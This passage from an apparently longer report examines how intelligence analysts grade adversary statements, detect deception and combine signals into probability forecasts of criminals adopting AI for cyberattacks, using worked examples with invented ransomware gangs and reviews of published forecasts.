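The companies' best defence is that their analysts get into closed channels that academics can't see, while Hughes and colleagues studied communities that anyone can join. Flashpoint reports that attackers now rely less on public communities and increasingly run AI models on their own machines. If so, studies of open forums will miss more of what matters. But the same trend would also make a count of discussions less useful, because the most capable criminals would contribute less to it.

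Companies could make their figures easier to check without exposing their informants. They could publish their search terms, AI's share of all discussions and the results of reading a random sample. They could also open their archives to outside researchers, as Flare Systems did for Dupont and colleagues.

Flashpoint's broader conclusion looks much better than KELA's, although the count of 22 million does little to explain why. KELA's head of AI research spoke of a "seismic shift" in March 2025, but Hughes and colleagues found little disruption on open forums through that December. Flashpoint's report concluded that AI-driven attacks had moved from experiment to operational use. News of the report appeared on 14 August 2026, shortly before the rise in attacks that the NCSC dates from September.

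### Checklists for spotting deception

Analysts have tried to turn lessons like these into routine questions. Heuer, an American intelligence veteran, recommended in 1981 that agencies give analysts aids to reasoning and consider setting up a special staff to look for deception. Barton Whaley, a historian of military deception, worked with a colleague on methods for noticing details that don't fit. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* gives four checklists and credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst who later wrote a handbook on analytic techniques with Heuer.

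The table applies them to two of the cases above.

| Checklist | Khrushchev's boasts | Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means: could someone gain by deceiving, and do they have a way to do it? | Yes: he wanted Americans to fear Soviet power, and boasting was free | Yes: a defector gains from having an important story |
| Past practice: has this adversary deceived in this way before? | A warning sign: Americans had recently overestimated Soviet bombers | Misleading: Iraq had hidden real weapons before, which made the story more believable |
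| Control of sources: who could manipulate the source, and how does the source know? | The boasts came from the interested party | Almost everything came from one man whom nobody had properly vetted |
| Independent evidence: does other evidence agree, and is anything missing? | Nobody had found the launch sites of a large force | Hardly any other source supported the story |

The questions about control and independent evidence would have helped most. The question about past practice could have made the error over Iraq worse, because Iraq had successfully hidden weapons before 1991, so some analysts took evidence against their theory as a sign that Iraq had become better at hiding them.

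Nobody seems to have published a test of the four checklists. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) reports one of the closest comparisons, a simulated battle in which the team playing the enemy attempted nine feints. A computer program identified four of them and human staff identified three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exercise was also easier than real intelligence work in one respect, because no forces were hidden.

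Researchers have studied a related technique, Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, more closely. Analysts using it list several explanations and compare each one with every piece of evidence. Stech and Elsässer warn that the usual form can make analysts easier to deceive, because it doesn't prompt them to ask how often the evidence would appear if the explanation were false. In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas and concludes that a country is enriching uranium. But companies also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines, and a government could release some cheaply to scare its neighbours. Their modified version requires analysts to estimate how probable the evidence is with and without the suspected programme, which amounts to a likelihood ratio.

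Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the original technique or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts were testing hypotheses in general rather than looking for deception, so the result is only indirect evidence about deception checklists. RAND, an American research organisation, found that intelligence agencies had made little effort to assess whether such structured techniques improve analysis.

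Experience may not help much with digital evidence either. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* argues that methods for detecting physical deception don't carry over to hacking, where investigators have long struggled to identify who is responsible. It suggests that analysts with the most training in physical deception may be the worst prepared for digital deception.

People who are looking for deception can also see too much of it. Heuer notes that historians write about successful deceptions and rarely about operations that involved none, so analysts easily remember examples of deception and overestimate how common it is. Suppose that 5 of 100 reports are deceptive, and a checklist flags 3 of them along with 19 of the 95 honest ones. A flagged report would then have only a 14% chance of being deceptive. An analyst who discarded all 22 flagged reports would lose 19 honest ones and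 still have 2 deceptive ones left.

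## How intelligence analysts grade and weight such reports

Intelligence agencies know that some of the reports they receive are lies, mistakes or repeats of other reports. They have standard methods for grading a report, comparing possible explanations for it and stating a conclusion. Researchers have tested several of these methods, and the results have often been disappointing.

### The Admiralty code

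Analysts in NATO countries grade raw reports with the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports were true. The number depends on how well the new report fits everything else the analyst knows, especially reports from other sources. Analysts should choose the two independently.

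In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains how likely a report was to be true if it was graded with only a letter or only a number. The table shows the code and their average answers.

| Source | Chance of truth | Information | Chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 86% | 1: confirmed by other sources | 93% |
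| B: usually reliable | 73% | 2: probably true | 79% |
| C: fairly reliable | 57% | 3: possibly true | 61% |
| D: not usually reliable | 36% | 4: doubtfully true | 38% |
| E: unreliable | 18% | 5: improbable | 21% |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | none given | 6: truth cannot be judged | none given |

F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgement, as with a source nobody has used before, so they are not the worst grades.

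### Grading three adversary statements

The following three predictions are invented. An unknown seller on a criminal forum boasts that AI will replace human hackers within a year. A memo on a laptop that police seized from a fraud gang tells members that AI will handle most conversations with victims by the summer. An article in a military journal predicts that AI will plan most air operations by 2035.

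An analyst could grade each statement as evidence of what the speaker expects. The seller's post gets an F because the seller has no history, and its number might be 4 because sellers profit from such boasts whether or not they believe them. The memo gets a B because the gang's leader wrote it and the leader's other memos on the laptop have proved accurate. Its number is 2 because police also found payments for AI accounts. The article gets an A because the journal has printed officers' real opinions for decades, and a 1 because other officers have made the same argument elsewhere.

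The grades are very different if the question is whether the predictions will come true:

| Statement | The speaker really expects this | It will happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forum seller's boast | F4 | F6 |
| Gang leader's memo | B2 | F6 |
| Military journal article | A1 | F6 |

To grade a prediction, an analyst would have to base the letter on how often the speaker's earlier predictions came true, and nobody has kept that record for any of the three. The analyst would have to base the number on other evidence about an event that hasn't happened yet. Tests of AI models could justify a number other than 6, but that number would then reflect the analyst's own forecast rather than the quality of the speaker's.

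Analysts therefore use the code to rate whether a report is true, and it has no separate rating for the speaker's skill at forecasting. An honest and well-informed speaker can still forecast badly. The gang's leader, for example, knows the gang's plans better than anyone but may know little about how fast AI will improve.

An A1 grade on the journal article supports only the claim that officers expect AI to plan most air operations by 2035. The captains in Samet's study gave an A1 report a 96% chance of being true, so a busy reader could easily conclude that the prediction itself is almost certain to come true. Agreement among officers doesn't confirm the prediction either, since they may all have read the same article.

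A forecaster can fill the gap by recording how many dated predictions each speaker has made and how many came true. Most adversaries will have a short or empty record, but an empty record is still a reason not to rely on an A1 grade.

### How people use the code in practice

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of how soldiers had graded reports in a US Army field exercise. According to Samet, 87% of the graded reports had a letter and number of matching rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), although these are only 6 of the 36 possible combinations. B2 alone made up 74%, and a grade shared by that many reports does little to help a reader decide which of them to believe.

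An analyst can reasonably match the number to the letter when they know nothing about a report except who sent it, because the source's reliability is then the best available guide to whether the report is true. But in that case the number adds no information to the letter, and a reader who treats the two as separate evidence will be too confident.

Choosing the number seems to be harder than choosing the letter. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from their instructors about 15% of the time and a different number 49% of the time. A diagram that led them through simple questions did not improve their grading.

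Samet tested how captains used the grades. The captains saw 100 pairs of reports, and the two reports in each pair predicted attacks on different camps. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, and the captains had to choose which camp was more likely to be attacked. They favoured the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later. On average, they gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) a 75% chance of being true, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38% chance.

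The captains largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, but not on what the ratings meant. Their estimates for "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%. One officer could therefore use that grade for a report he thought slightly more likely false than true, and another could read it as a strong reason to act.

In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 people without that background. They had participants rate the same grades twice on several qualities to measure how consistent each person was. Both groups were more consistent when the letter and number differed moderately, as in A3, than when they conflicted strongly, as in A5.

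An earlier study found that people were most consistent when the letter and number matched, but Kelly and colleagues did not find this. The difference seems to come from the scoring. The earlier method tended to give smaller errors to ratings near 0 or 100, which are common for matching grades, while the new one mildly penalises them. There is therefore better evidence that strongly conflicting grades reduce consistency than that matching grades improve it.

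The wording of the question also mattered. The analysts preferred A5 to E1 when Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, but preferred E1 when asked how likely it was to be accurate. An agency that wants to know whether a report is true may therefore get an opinion of the source instead if it asks its staff whether they "trust" the report.

### Why adversary statements get conflicting grades

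Adversaries know more about their own plans than anyone else, and they have the most reason to mislead people about them. Suppose a ransomware gang that has often lied to the press announces that it now uses AI to choose its victims. The gang deserves an E for reliability, but if investigators find its prompts on a seized server, the information deserves a 1 for credibility. E1 is one of the combinations that people find hard to judge consistently.

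Private documents can produce the opposite conflict. A programmer whose progress reports have always been accurate may write that a new tool can break into any bank, although every test of similar tools has failed. That report would be close to A5. The programmer might have made a breakthrough or started exaggerating to please the boss, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did.

Forum posts often come from new accounts, which get an F however plausible the post is. An experienced criminal who opens a new account after an arrest or a dispute gets the same F as a novice. Samet left F and 6 out of the comparisons because they don't stand for any level of reliability or truth, so the study gives no guidance on how to read an F2.

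Analysts can avoid some of these conflicts by splitting a statement into separate claims. If the gang announces that it has an AI tool and will use it against hospitals, the server may contain proof of the tool but nothing about the targets. The analyst can then grade the claim about the tool E1 and the claim about hospitals E6. A single grade for the whole announcement would overstate the evidence for the threat to hospitals or understate the evidence for the tool.

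### Comparing explanations

Analysts also have to work out why an adversary made a statement. Heuer, an American intelligence veteran who studied deception, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses for questions like this. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes its eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and marks in a table whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then discards evidence that fits every explanation, draws a tentative conclusion, and checks how far it depends on a few critical items. Finally, the analyst reports how likely each explanation is and names future events that would show the conclusion was wrong.

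Heuer's main rule is to prefer whichever explanation the evidence contradicts least. Supporting evidence counts for less, because a false explanation can have plenty of it if the same evidence also supports the true one.

In this invented example, a ransomware gang says that AI will run its next attacks from start to finish:

| Evidence | Preparing such attacks | Pure bluff | Using AI only to write messages |
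|---|---|---|---|
| The gang made the announcement | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Its recent attacks look the same as before | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It has paid for heavy use of an AI model for three months | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Its messages to victims have improved in several languages | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| It is paying a programmer to connect AI models to hacking tools | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
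| Items against the explanation | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The announcement fits all three explanations, so the analyst discards it, even though it prompted the analysis. The payments and the better messages count against a pure bluff but don't distinguish between the other two explanations. Only the programmer's job does, so the conclusion that the gang is preparing AI-run attacks depends on the evidence about the programmer, which the analyst should check first.

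The example also has some of the weaknesses that critics have found in the method. The messages probably improved because the gang paid for the model, so counting both items against a bluff partly counts the same fact twice. The method also discards evidence rated "consistent" with both explanations, even when it favors one. If recent attacks would look unchanged 90% of the time under a bluff but only 45% of the time during preparations, the lack of change is evidence for a bluff. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, also report the objection that an analyst who looks only at evidence against each explanation may reject the true one.

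The trial with 50 analysts, described in the discussion of deception, found little benefit from the method. Dhami and colleagues report that 80% of the analysts who had not learned it still rearranged the evidence into a similar table. Training may have made little difference partly because analysts already did some of what it taught.

In a newer experiment, Dhami and colleagues gave 161 staff and students at a British university 12 items of evidence about two hypotheses. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, and those who also considered contrary evidence would choose the other. Participants saw the evidence as plain text, in Heuer's layout with the hypotheses in columns, or in a table with the hypotheses in rows. Only the table with hypotheses in rows made them significantly less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. The researchers suggest that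 people find it easier to read across one hypothesis at a time.

They also tested 62 Dutch military analysts, most of whom took contrary evidence and its credibility into account. If other analysts are similar, most don't have the bias the method is meant to correct, at least in simple exercises.

Otzipka and Volbert's experiment is closer to the problem of judging an adversary's statement, because participants had to decide whether someone was telling the truth. Otzipka and Volbert told 159 people with a background in legal psychology that the defence, the victim's lawyers or the court had hired them to assess a statement in an abuse case. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the statement more than those working for the victim's side did. Heuer's method did not significantly reduce this difference. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants, so they could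 have missed a small benefit.

Some earlier experiments found that the method helped people recognise which evidence was informative, and that seems to be the part most worth keeping. A forecaster can ask which evidence distinguishes between the explanations without then adding up the items inconsistent with each one.

### Capability or intention

Analysts who specialise in warning governments of attacks have long argued about whether to give more weight to an enemy's capabilities or its intentions. A traditional military rule is to judge only capabilities. Cynthia Grabo, an American warning analyst, challenged this rule in a handbook she wrote in the early 1970s.

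Grabo argued that the rule came from the needs of commanders in the field, who have to prepare for anything the army in front of them could do the next morning. But a government needs to know whether an attack is coming, and most countries that could attack never do. She also thought that evidence of capability could not be separated from evidence of intent, because an unusually large military build-up is often one of the best signs of what an enemy intends.

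The best argument for the traditional rule is that intentions are easy to hide and quick to change, while armies take years to build and are hard to conceal. A leader may not decide until the last day, so even a perfect spy would have no decision to report before then. A country that wrongly trusts a rival's good intentions may also have no defence ready when it discovers the mistake.

Britain's early Cold War record shows how hard intentions are to judge. In 1951, the country's Joint Intelligence Committee commissioned a review of its own assessments of Communist intentions, which Riehle (2025) describes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* Of 36 assessments since 1947, the reviewers classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect, a success rate of 89% among those they could score. But the committee had completely missed the Soviet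 blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950. The reviewers also admitted that the committee had sometimes worded its judgements vaguely enough to allow a wide margin of error.

Judging capability alone has also failed, as it did in the American forecasts of Soviet missiles.

AI weakens the case for the traditional rule because a criminal group's capability now changes quickly. A gang can download a better open model in an afternoon, and so can thousands of others. Forecasters of AI misuse therefore need evidence of intention to estimate who will act and when. Capability is still a good guide to which defences to build, since those take time and must work against any attacker.

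Grabo's point about unusual preparations also applies to AI. When a gang automatically registers thousands of chatbot accounts, it reveals both capability and intention.

### Stating the conclusion

Once analysts have reached a judgement, they have to express it so that readers understand how sure they are. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives the text, including these terms for probability:

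| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgement, which depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on how well they understand the subject. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. An analyst could write: "The gang will probably use AI to negotiate with victims by December. We have low confidence in this judgement because it is based on one forum post." Stating confidence as well as probability is useful because a 60% forecast based on one post may change completely the next day, while one based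 on years of evidence probably won't.

The directive also suits adversary statements better than the Admiralty code does. Under it, analysts should describe a source's motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the possibility of deception. They would have to mention the forum seller's profit motive and say whether the military journal's author knows anything about AI. They should also state clearly when an event is likely to happen, which matters for any forecast of AI misuse.

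Critics within American intelligence think that separating probability from confidence has failed. A 2019 paper that ODNI later released calls the two "distinct but related" (National Intelligence University, 2024). As an example of a nonsensical pair, it describes an analyst who writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then expresses low confidence in that judgement. An analyst with such poor evidence should not have been almost certain. The paper also reports that agencies used different criteria for confidence and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

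Different organisations also attach different numbers to the same words. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% on NATO's scale. A forecast of 85% is therefore "likely" for NATO but "very likely" for an American agency. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports that 1,202 people in an experiment understood NATO's terms in ways significantly closer to the official meanings when they saw the numerical ranges. According to CIA's *ICs Struggle to Express*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines as early as January 1976, but later dropped the experiment.

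ODNI also grades a sample of finished reports against the directive's standards each year. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether people could apply a simplified version of the scheme consistently (*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*). In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students graded 27 reports and agreed poorly, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Another 36 students, who first practised in small groups for 45 minutes, scored 0.61. The samples were too small to rule out chance, and the students who had practised still disagreed about how well the reports described their sources.

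One of the nine standards of good practice is to make accurate judgements, but Riehle explains that ODNI's graders leave it out because accuracy is hard to determine. A report can therefore earn top marks for describing its sources and considering alternatives even if its forecast is wrong. This is defensible for one report, since good 70% forecasts should be wrong three times in ten. But an agency that doesn't check accuracy over hundreds of reports can't tell whether its 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time.

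Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, ran this kind of check on 63,130 judgements by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. In the directive's terms, their "very likely" should have been "likely". About 96% of them would have done better by making every judgement with less certainty. They were especially prone to false positives, meaning they gave too high a probability to things that were not true. Someone with the same habit would expect more adversaries to adopt AI, and sooner, than actually do.

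Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. But they were answering survey questions quickly, without the research and review that go into an official report. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts in which Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Lowering every high estimate could therefore make an agency's forecasts worse, so the agency needs to score its past forecasts before deciding how to correct new ones.

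## Turning the signals into a probability

After grading the reports, an analyst still has to combine them into a single forecast. In the following example, the ransomware gang and all the figures are invented.

### A question with a clear test

At the end of 2026, a forecaster wants to know whether the gang will use an AI agent, which works with little supervision, to break into a victim's network during 2027. The forecaster first has to write down what counts as a yes.

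The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful model. The initiative asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in any of 19 countries before 1 July 2026. The rules listed who could attribute the attack to a state and gave examples of disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. They excluded blocked attacks and pure espionage. The rules on AI were looser. Phishing messages written by AI could count, as could any attack that a credible report called "AI-powered", so the answer could have depended on a journalist's choice of words.

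For the invented gang, the answer is yes if an AI agent chose and ran commands against a real victim in 2027, and if police, a court, a government agency or one of ten named security companies reports this by 30 June 2028, citing logs or recovered tools. The extra six months allow for slow investigations. The gang's own claims don't count, because otherwise the same boast could both raise the forecast and be used as evidence that the answer is yes.

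### The base rate

Suppose investigators have reported that 4 of 40 comparable gangs first used AI in this way during 2026, a base rate of 10%. Three of the four started in the last three months of the year, after attacks using AI began to rise. At the start of that quarter, 39 gangs had not yet used AI in this way, so the quarterly rate was 3 in 39. If that rate continued, about 27% of the remaining gangs would start during 2027.

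Three gangs are too few to establish a trend, so a forecaster could defend any starting point between 10% and 27%. This forecast starts at 10%. A forecaster who starts higher because of the autumn rise has already used that evidence and should not count it again as a signal.

The 10% covers only uses that investigators reported, as does the question. If they discover half of all uses, the true rate is 20%. Someone deciding how much to spend on defences would care more about the true rate.

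### Allowing for deception

In December the gang tells a journalist that AI will soon run its attacks. Suppose an honest gang would say this 60% of the time if it was going to use AI in 2027 and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the forecast from 10% to 25%.

The gang may not be honest, since a frightened victim is more likely to pay. If the probability that it is deceiving people is d, the ratio becomes:

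LR = [(1 − d)h1 + d·b1] / [(1 − d)h0 + d·b0]

Here h is the chance that an honest speaker makes the statement, and b is the chance that a deceptive one does. The 1 means the event is coming, and the 0 means it is not. The formula averages over the two kinds of speaker and assumes that deception is equally likely whether or not the event is coming. The last column of the table adds two other signals, explained below.

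| Assumption about the gang | Ratio for the boast | Forecast after the boast | Forecast after all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly honest (d = 0) | 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 30% chance of deception; bluffers boast half the time in either case | 1.97 | 18% | 34% |
| 60% chance of deception; bluffers boast half the time in either case | 1.42 | 14% | 28% |
| 60% chance of deception; bluffers boast 20% of the time if the event is coming and 80% if not | 0.64 | 7% | 15% |

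In the last row, the boast lowers the forecast. This could happen if gangs with a working AI tool prefer to keep it secret, while gangs without one boast to frighten their victims. In that case, a boast provides no evidence either way when the chance of deception is 40%, and is evidence against the event when the chance is higher.

The boast should also make the forecaster trust the gang less. In the third row, bluffers boast about twice as often as honest gangs do overall, so hearing the boast raises the chance of deception from 60% to 76%. A second boast from the same gang should therefore count for less than the first. The rest of this forecast uses the third row's ratio of 1.42.

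Next, an informant reports that the gang has hired a programmer to connect AI models to hacking tools. Suppose that 30% of gangs that are about to use AI make such a hire, compared with 5% of other gangs. A confirmed hire would have a ratio of 6, but the forecaster has only the informant's word. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, gives a formula for evidence that comes through a witness. It depends partly on a "lie factor", the chance that the witness reports something that didn't happen divided by the chance that the witness reports it when it did. With a lie factor of 0.1, the ratio is:

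(0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70) / (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.37 / 0.145 ≈ 2.6

A fairly small chance of a false report removes more than half of the signal's strength. Real hires are rare among gangs that aren't going to use AI, so most reports of a hire at those gangs would be false.

Finally, investigators have seen no sign that the gang buys access to AI models, but they would probably miss such purchases. If they would see nothing 85% of the time when the gang is about to use AI and 90% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 0.94. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.42, 2.6 and 0.94 gives odds of about 0.39 to 1, or a probability of 28%.

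The other rows give final probabilities from 15% to 45%, although they differ only in the assumption about one boast. A forecaster who publishes 28% should also publish that range.

### Ten copies of one report

After the interview, ten websites report that the gang will soon use AI. All ten reports come from that one interview, so together they justify raising the probability only from 10% to 14%. A forecaster who treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 1.42 ten times, for a combined ratio of about 34, and raise the probability to 79%.

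According to *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, sources are independent if each one's report depends only on the fact it concerns, and not on what the others say. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that some methods for combining sources assume this independence. When the forecaster can trace every report to the interview, they can easily correct for dependence by grouping the reports by origin and counting each group once. If a report adds first-hand evidence, such as a sample of the gang's code, the forecaster applies a further ratio for that evidence alone.

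Often nobody knows where the reports came from. The forecaster can then include the chance of copying, c, in the calculation. If one source would make the claim with probability p1 when the event is coming and p0 when it isn't, the ratio for ten matching reports is:

LR = [c·p1 + (1 − c)·p1¹⁰] / [c·p0 + (1 − c)·p0¹⁰]

For the boast, p1 is 0.54 and p0 is 0.38. Suppose the forecaster initially sees only a 10% chance that the ten websites copied a single source. The combined ratio is still just 1.47, and the forecast stays at 14%. Ten independent sources that each make the claim about half the time would all make it only about once in 500 times, but if the websites are copies, only one source has to make it. Perfect agreement is therefore much better evidence of copying than of the gang's plans.

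This result depends on each source being fairly likely to stay silent. If each independent source would make the claim 95% of the time when the event was coming, ten matching reports would be less suspicious and could justify a much larger update.

### From one probability to a range of dates

The 28% is for the whole of 2027, but a company planning its defences may need to know about March. Suppose the gang hired the programmer at the very end of 2026. Among earlier gangs that made such a hire and later used AI, 10% did so within three months, 40% within six, 70% within a year and 90% within two years. If 28% is the chance for the first year, the chance that the gang ever does it is 28% divided by 0.7, or 40%. Multiplying the 40% by each share gives the other dates:

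| Deadline | Chance if lead times match earlier gangs | Chance if lead times are twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 4% | not estimated |
| End of June 2027 | 16% | 4% |
| End of December 2027 | 28% | 16% |
| End of December 2028 | 36% | 28% |
| Ever | 40% | 40% |

If the forecaster considers the two columns equally likely, the forecast for 2027 falls to 22%. Uncertainty about lead time doesn't change the chance that the gang will eventually use AI, but it moves some of that chance to later years. The lags on the Dread forum can't supply these lead times because they measure only the time between one discussion and another.

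Each month without an attack should also change the forecast. With the first column's numbers, if June ends without an attack, the chance of one in the rest of 2027 is 12 out of the remaining 84, or 14%. The forecasters on the RAND question made a similar adjustment. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* recorded a consensus of 15% in early 2026 and a final forecast of 4%.

However, a month with few reports may only mean that reports are slow to arrive. Martin reported that in early November 2026 experts had still not observed a rise in exploitation, but the NCSC later dated the start of the rise in AI attacks to September. A forecaster who assumed October's reports were complete would have lowered the forecast while attacks were increasing.

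The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and people with strong records in forecasting tournaments in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If it happened, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these medians suggests about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The question includes accidents, so these numbers are too high for misuse alone.

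### Adding capability tests and the record of use

Besides adversaries' expectations, a forecaster has tests of AI models and evidence of how criminals have already used the models. These three kinds of evidence often reflect the same events. For example, a new model does well on a hacking test, forum members get excited about the result, and a security company describes their excitement in a report.

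Suppose a cheap new model passes a hacking test. The chance of a pass was 60% if the gang will use AI in 2027 and 40% if it won't, so the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 10% forecast to 14%. Forum members then get excited, which they do 90% of the time when a model passes and 30% of the time when it doesn't, regardless of the gang's plans. The forecaster already knows the test result, so the excitement adds nothing and the forecast should stay at 14%. Taken alone, the excitement has a ratio of 1.22, because it suggests that a model has passed. Multiplying the two ratios would give 1.83 and wrongly raise the forecast to 17%. For every new item, the forecaster should ask how likely it is given everything already included.

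Another way to avoid double counting is to use each kind of evidence in a separate part of the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage it does. They first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts, and language models imitating experts, then estimated how the numbers would change as AI scored higher on two tests of hacking skill.

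They used test scores to estimate all four factors, but adversary signals could improve the estimates of how many attackers use AI and how often they attack. Suppose 100 gangs each make 10 attempts a year and 2% succeed, for a total of 20 successful attacks. Suppose also that tests suggest AI would raise the success rate to 3%. If every gang adopted it, there would be 30 successful attacks a year. If signals suggest that only 20 gangs will adopt it, the forecast is 22.

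Signals may be most useful for estimating quantities, such as the number of attackers. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate AI's effects on one kind of attack, the experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities of success. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Who takes the test also matters. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, to measure how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. A result like that comes closer to an ordinary gang's success rate than the score of a model working alone in a laboratory does.

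Records of how attackers have used AI are mainly useful for setting the base rate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), for example, classifies a year of attackers' misuse of AI by technique. If a forecaster estimated success rates from 2026 attacks and then added the improvement that tests suggest AI provides, they would count part of AI's effect twice, because some of those attackers were already using it. Murray and colleagues avoid this by starting from attacks that used little or no AI, but such a baseline will become harder to find.

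### How published forecasts have fared

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. This material probably includes adversary signals, but the assessment doesn't link its judgements to particular sources, so readers can't tell how much the signals contributed.

The NCSC judged it "highly likely", which means roughly 80–90% on the British government's scale, that criminals would use AI more by 2027. They did, but almost any increase would have made this forecast right. It also judged the development of fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", or roughly 25–35%, because skilled people would still have to take part. Six months later, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI had done an estimated 80–90% of the work. News came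 in December 2026 that two models had solved the UK's hardest hacking test. The event the NCSC called unlikely has arguably happened if a laboratory demonstration counts as "development", but the question may still be open if only a real attack with no human involvement counts. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" includes 2027.

The NCSC's earlier assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, said in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years. That period has ended, but the forecast is hard to score without an agreed measure of volume or impact. The agency's newer forecasts run to 2028. According to one that Martin quotes, it is "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by then. This forecast is easier to check because it specifies a kind of attack, a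 target and a date.

Google's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026*, published in November 2025, openly relies on what the company has seen adversaries do. One of its headings is "Adversaries Fully Embrace AI", and MSSP Alert quotes its prediction that attackers' use of AI would move "decisively from the exception" in 2026. Events as of autumn 2026 suggest that the prediction had the right direction. It would be more impressive if it included a number, since Google also sells security services and would probably have made a similar prediction in a quieter year.

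Forecasting tournaments do attach numbers, so their forecasts can be given a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 28% scores 0.52 if the event happens and 0.08 if it doesn't. On the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) was about an attack in which language models played an important part, and *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) was about a disaster widely blamed on an AI cyberattack. The table compares these two questions with the RAND question.

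| Event | Forecasters | Final forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack using language models before 2025 | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| Billion-dollar infrastructure disaster from an AI cyberattack before 2025 | 82 | 0.5% | No |
| State attack using AI disrupts critical infrastructure before July 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

All three Brier scores are below 0.002, but this is weak evidence of foresight. Final forecasts are easy because little time is left, and someone who answered 1% to every question about a disaster would have scored just as well. The background to the RAND question described recent state attacks, including the campaign Anthropic disclosed, so the forecasters had some record of use to work from. None of the three results shows whether anyone benefited from watching adversaries. The questions were also about dramatic events, whereas the change in autumn 2026 was a rise in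 fairly ordinary attacks.

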